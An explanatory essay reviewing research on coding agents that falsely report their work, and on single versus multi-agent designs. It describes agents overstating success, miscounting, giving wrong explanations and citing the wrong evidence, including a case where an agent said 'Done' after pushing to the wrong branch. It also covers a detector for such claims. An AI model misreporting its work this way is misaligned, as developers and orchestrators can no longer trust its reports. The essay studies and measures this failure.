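OverclaimBench and similar experiments measure false reports on tasks that researchers chose. Public logs of everyday programming better show how often such reports occur in ordinary work. But most reports in these logs went from an agent to a person, so the logs provide little evidence about what workers tell orchestrators.

### What developers objected to

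*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers had exported to public projects, and 5,785 from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions logged publicly with the developers' consent. The researchers looked for misalignment episodes, in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidates, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that had enough evidence. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

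Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 3,640. This is a share of objections, not of sessions, since one session can contain several episodes and many contain none. The most common problem, at 38.33%, was breaking an explicit instruction. This often occurred together with misreporting because an agent claimed to have met a condition that it had not.

In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address, and the program failed because its database had no column for one.

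This method misses every false report that the developer did not notice, or noticed and fixed without comment. Tang and colleagues also merged subagents' output into the turns of the agent that called them, so their figures can't show whether a false claim began with a subagent or the agent that called it.

The share of episodes involving false reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The share was also higher for agents run from a command line (26.66%) than for agents inside code editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions made up more of the later data. The rise was not statistically significant within either group.

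### False claims in 435 work reports

In a later study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports directly instead of relying on developers' objections. They randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 after excluding unsuitable ones. One researcher compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and they left claims unresolved when the records could not settle them.

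They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. Most individual claims were accurate, though. The scores published for an automatic detector imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims with a clear verdict (21%) were unfaithful.

Unfaithful claims include overclaims, but also wrong counts and mistaken explanations. Yang and colleagues separately classified, by type, 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They found these claims through the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled, so the two studies are not independent. A claim could belong to more than one category.

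| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although two controls on the page still lacked the requested menu |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A to-do list has 14 open items, when it has 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A program never prints its closing message in test mode, when it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The live service is "deployed and healthy", based on a check of an older version |

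Agents that overstated their success had often done some real work. In 56 of the claims, the agent treated an edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of its host program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

In one case, a program played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that this component produced a silent stream, though no test had established this. The uncertainty was lost somewhere between the assessment and the user, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues leave the study of reports that subagents send to orchestrators for future research.

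The 37% figure may be different for private company code or for newer models. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers volunteered their logs, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated. The figure may also be too low for the sample itself, because Yang and colleagues included reports with unresolved claims in the total.

### 225 passing tests and the wrong branch

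In one of the admitted cases, a user wanted an agent to update an open pull request. The pull request tracked one branch (a separate line of changes) in the contributor's fork, a personal copy of the project.

The agent merged the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a new branch and then reported "Done". But it had created the branch in the main project, so the pull request had not changed.

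The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing to a branch with the expected name, again in the main project, and the pull request still didn't change. It eventually found the mistake, connected to the fork and pushed the merged work there. This time it checked the pull request itself, which now contained the right commit and had no conflicts.

Merging, testing and pushing had all succeeded, but that did not guarantee the parent goal, so the implication clause failed. The code was sound, so running the 225 tests again would not have helped, and someone had to look at the pull request. Yang and colleagues describe no delegation in this case, but an orchestrator that received the same report from a worker would need to do the same.

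An agent can also deliver its work to the right place too late. In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR". The project had accepted the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the accepted version did not include it.

### How users responded and what a detector caught

Resolving an admitted false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). These times exclude the gaps before users replied, so they do not measure how long people spent on the problem.

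Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of 849 messages from these cases, compared with 17.9% of 849 messages from other sessions. Every case began with a challenge, which accounts for some of the difference, but the share was still 30.7% without those first challenges. The software was often still broken, so users may have been unhappy about that as well as the report.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trace. Its instructions draw on the categories of false claims. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The following counts are inferred from the published percentages.

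| Method | Caught, out of 484 unfaithful claims | False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2%) |
| Simple request | 289 (60%) | 78 (4%) |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two kinds of claim, was 93.1%, compared with 80.4% for the baseline. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the baseline missed. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had not checked that the file existed.

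These results are much more encouraging than Advani's, in which language models could barely tell false success from real success. But Advani used older models and asked them about the whole task, while FaithDetector checked individual claims. The researchers who labelled the claims also designed the detector, and they warn that their labels may share its errors. They did not test whether showing the detector's findings to an agent or a user leads to better work.

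A program could run a similar check on a worker's report before the orchestrator uses it. The program would need the worker's trace, which products such as Kimi Code save. This check would not replace an end-to-end check, because a report can accurately describe the wrong work.

### Bugs in agent software and a survey of its developers

Some failures come from the software that runs the agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 385 from 13,602 resolved bug reports and accepted fixes in 40 open-source projects. Most were familiar software problems. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that a project relied on (21.9%).

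A few of the bugs directly affected delegation. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, faulty delegation code stopped some agents from running. MetaGPT combined the output of parallel agents incorrectly. Another 47 faults involved error handling and robustness. In some of these, the software hid errors, so a program could continue as if a failed step had worked.

Shah and colleagues then asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each of their 34 fault types was in practice, and the average rating was 3.97 out of 5. The developers' written comments relate more directly to unfinished tasks. One wrote that in multi-agent systems "the biggest problems come from coordination between agents". Several participants described related failures, such as agents misreading each other's messages or waiting on each other in a circle.

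Another respondent suggested a separate category for output that "looks correct but is logically wrong". As an example, the researchers describe agents that report success even though the code failed to compile or pass its checks. They do not count how many developers had seen this.

Only six of the analysed bugs were coordination faults, but the researchers used that category for timing and synchronisation errors, while the respondents' comment about coordination also covered delegation and misunderstood messages. Bug trackers may also miss such failures, because a developer who gets a bad result from a vague instruction has no obvious line of code to report.

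Shah and colleagues recruited volunteers by emailing leading contributors to the projects they had studied and posting the survey on Discord and Reddit. Volunteers can show that a failure occurs in practice, describe how it happens and point out what a taxonomy has missed, but they can't show how common the failure is. Developers with strong opinions or unusual problems may be more likely to answer, and those who have given up on agents may never see the invitation. A larger sample of volunteers would not remove this bias. The ratings also measure relevance rather than frequency. Although 83.8% of respondents agreed that the taxonomy broadly matched their experience, they did so after reading it, which is easier than producing the same list unaided.

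### The case for staying with one agent

Companies that build agents see many more projects than researchers do, but they rarely publish enough detail for others to check their conclusions. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs and then got equivalent results by improving one agent's prompt. In Anthropic's testing, several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, but the article doesn't specify the tasks.

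The main argument is that every handoff can lose information. In one experiment, Anthropic gave planning, programming, testing and reviewing to different agents, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds that when one worker finds something another needs, the orchestrator has to recognise its importance and pass it on. Important details are often lost after several handoffs.

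Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured this kind of loss in groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two investments. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The experiment shows that agents can fail to share or act on decisive information. The groups had no orchestrator, so it doesn't show how often one would miss that information.

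Other builders favour simple designs too. In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig draws on experience with OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, to argue for using one agent. *Building an internal agent* describes a company's system whose developer added subagents but has not found them particularly important. Nous Research's *Delegation Patterns* recommends that the main agent make quick edits itself and that it keep any task that needs the user's input, because Nous's subagents can't ask the user questions. A subagent with an ambiguous instruction may therefore have to guess.

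### The case for delegating early

The best measurements in favour of delegation come from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026), a guest article for OpenHands about a system called CAID. In CAID, a manager agent maps which parts of a project depend on others and gives each worker a separate copy of the code. When a worker finishes, the manager merges its changes, resolves any conflicts and revises the plan. The manager reviews the whole result at the end.

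CAID scored 14.3 percentage points higher than a single agent on Commit0, where agents build Python libraries, and 26.7 points higher on PaperBench, where they reproduce research papers. Allowing the single agent more steps did not close the gap, because the agent repeated itself without making progress or broke working code. When the workers all edited one shared copy, performance fell significantly. Geng concludes that developers should try several agents sooner when a single agent stalls on a long task.

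CAID ran on older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and controlled comparisons on other benchmarks have found single agents at least as good at the same cost. Still, Samway and colleagues also found that delegating the programming worked best on Commit0, whose ready-made outlines define much of the interface between workers in advance. Neubig co-authored the CAID research, which suggests that this disagreement is about which tasks suit one agent.

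Delegation can also widen a search. Anthropic had 45 cooperating agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so each found flaws that the other missed.

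Agents in that search did not need each other's results. When Anthropic asked similar groups of agents to build a fantasy game, newer models merged most of their proposed changes, but every game was still poor. The games had confusing interfaces and ran at a speed unsuited to human players.

Other claims for delegation have less support. Osmani writes in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that three focused agents "consistently outperform" one generalist working three times as long, but the comparisons at equal cost contradict this for several tasks. Runkle, writing for LangChain, cites Anthropic's finding that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on research tasks. But the evaluation was internal, and the models date from 2025.

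### Where to divide the work

Developers disagree about where to divide a task between agents. Vercel's *Why Delegate* argues that on a task with fifty steps, a single agent mixes up exploring, planning, making changes and checking them, so separate agents should do these jobs. Anthropic advises against dividing work on a feature this way because the stages share too much information. It recommends having the same agent write a feature and its tests, and dividing work only when the parts need little of each other's context, such as research on two different markets.

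The disagreement depends on whether later steps need the details that a worker leaves out of its report. Both companies would use a worker for a question with a short answer. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of finding an existing function for formatting dates. The agent writing the feature needs to know where the function is, but not which files the worker searched. But if the worker discovers that the function assumes a particular time zone and doesn't report it, the omission could cause an integration failure.

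Instructions matter as much as boundaries. LangChain quotes Anthropic's account of an orchestrator that asked several workers to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three could have reported their work as complete, even though the combined research had gaps and repetition. OpenHands' *Automating Massive Refactors with Parallel Agents* describes the hardest part of large changes to existing code as dividing the project into individually achievable tasks. OpenHands' tools require developers to specify both how to fix the code and how to check the fix.

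### Advice on checking long-running work

Anthropic recommends a separate worker for verification and says the most significant danger is "early victory", in which this worker approves the result after running one or two tests. Developers should tell it to run the complete test suite and try inputs that the program should reject. For agents that work in parallel for long periods, Anthropic suggests testing the whole system after combining their work. If repeated repairs fail, the agents should stop at a fixed limit and either ask a person or return their best attempt with a list of the remaining problems.

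This advice comes mostly from experience, and it has a gap: in the wrong-branch case, a verifier told to run every test would have approved the work. Anthropic also says that a verifier needs little background, but in Farrag's experiment, reviewers without the original conversation missed nearly every contradiction of a requirement stated only in that conversation. A verifier needs the history of the work unless its instructions contain all the requirements, including where the agent should deliver the result.

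Yang and colleagues propose that reports include the exact version checked, the conditions of the check and anything still untested. The report on the plugin, for example, should have included the fact that the plugin had started with a simulated program and that nobody had tried the real one. An orchestrator could then assign the missing test instead of inferring that it had happened. The researchers have not tested whether such reports change what recipients do.

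Anthropic says that more capable orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, are increasingly able to judge workers' results without a separate verifier. Anthropic gives no measurements for this, and in its later system card for Claude Opus 5 it mentions signs that the model can pass on workers' claims unverified. Until someone measures how often that happens, a separate check is a sensible precaution for work where errors would have serious consequences.
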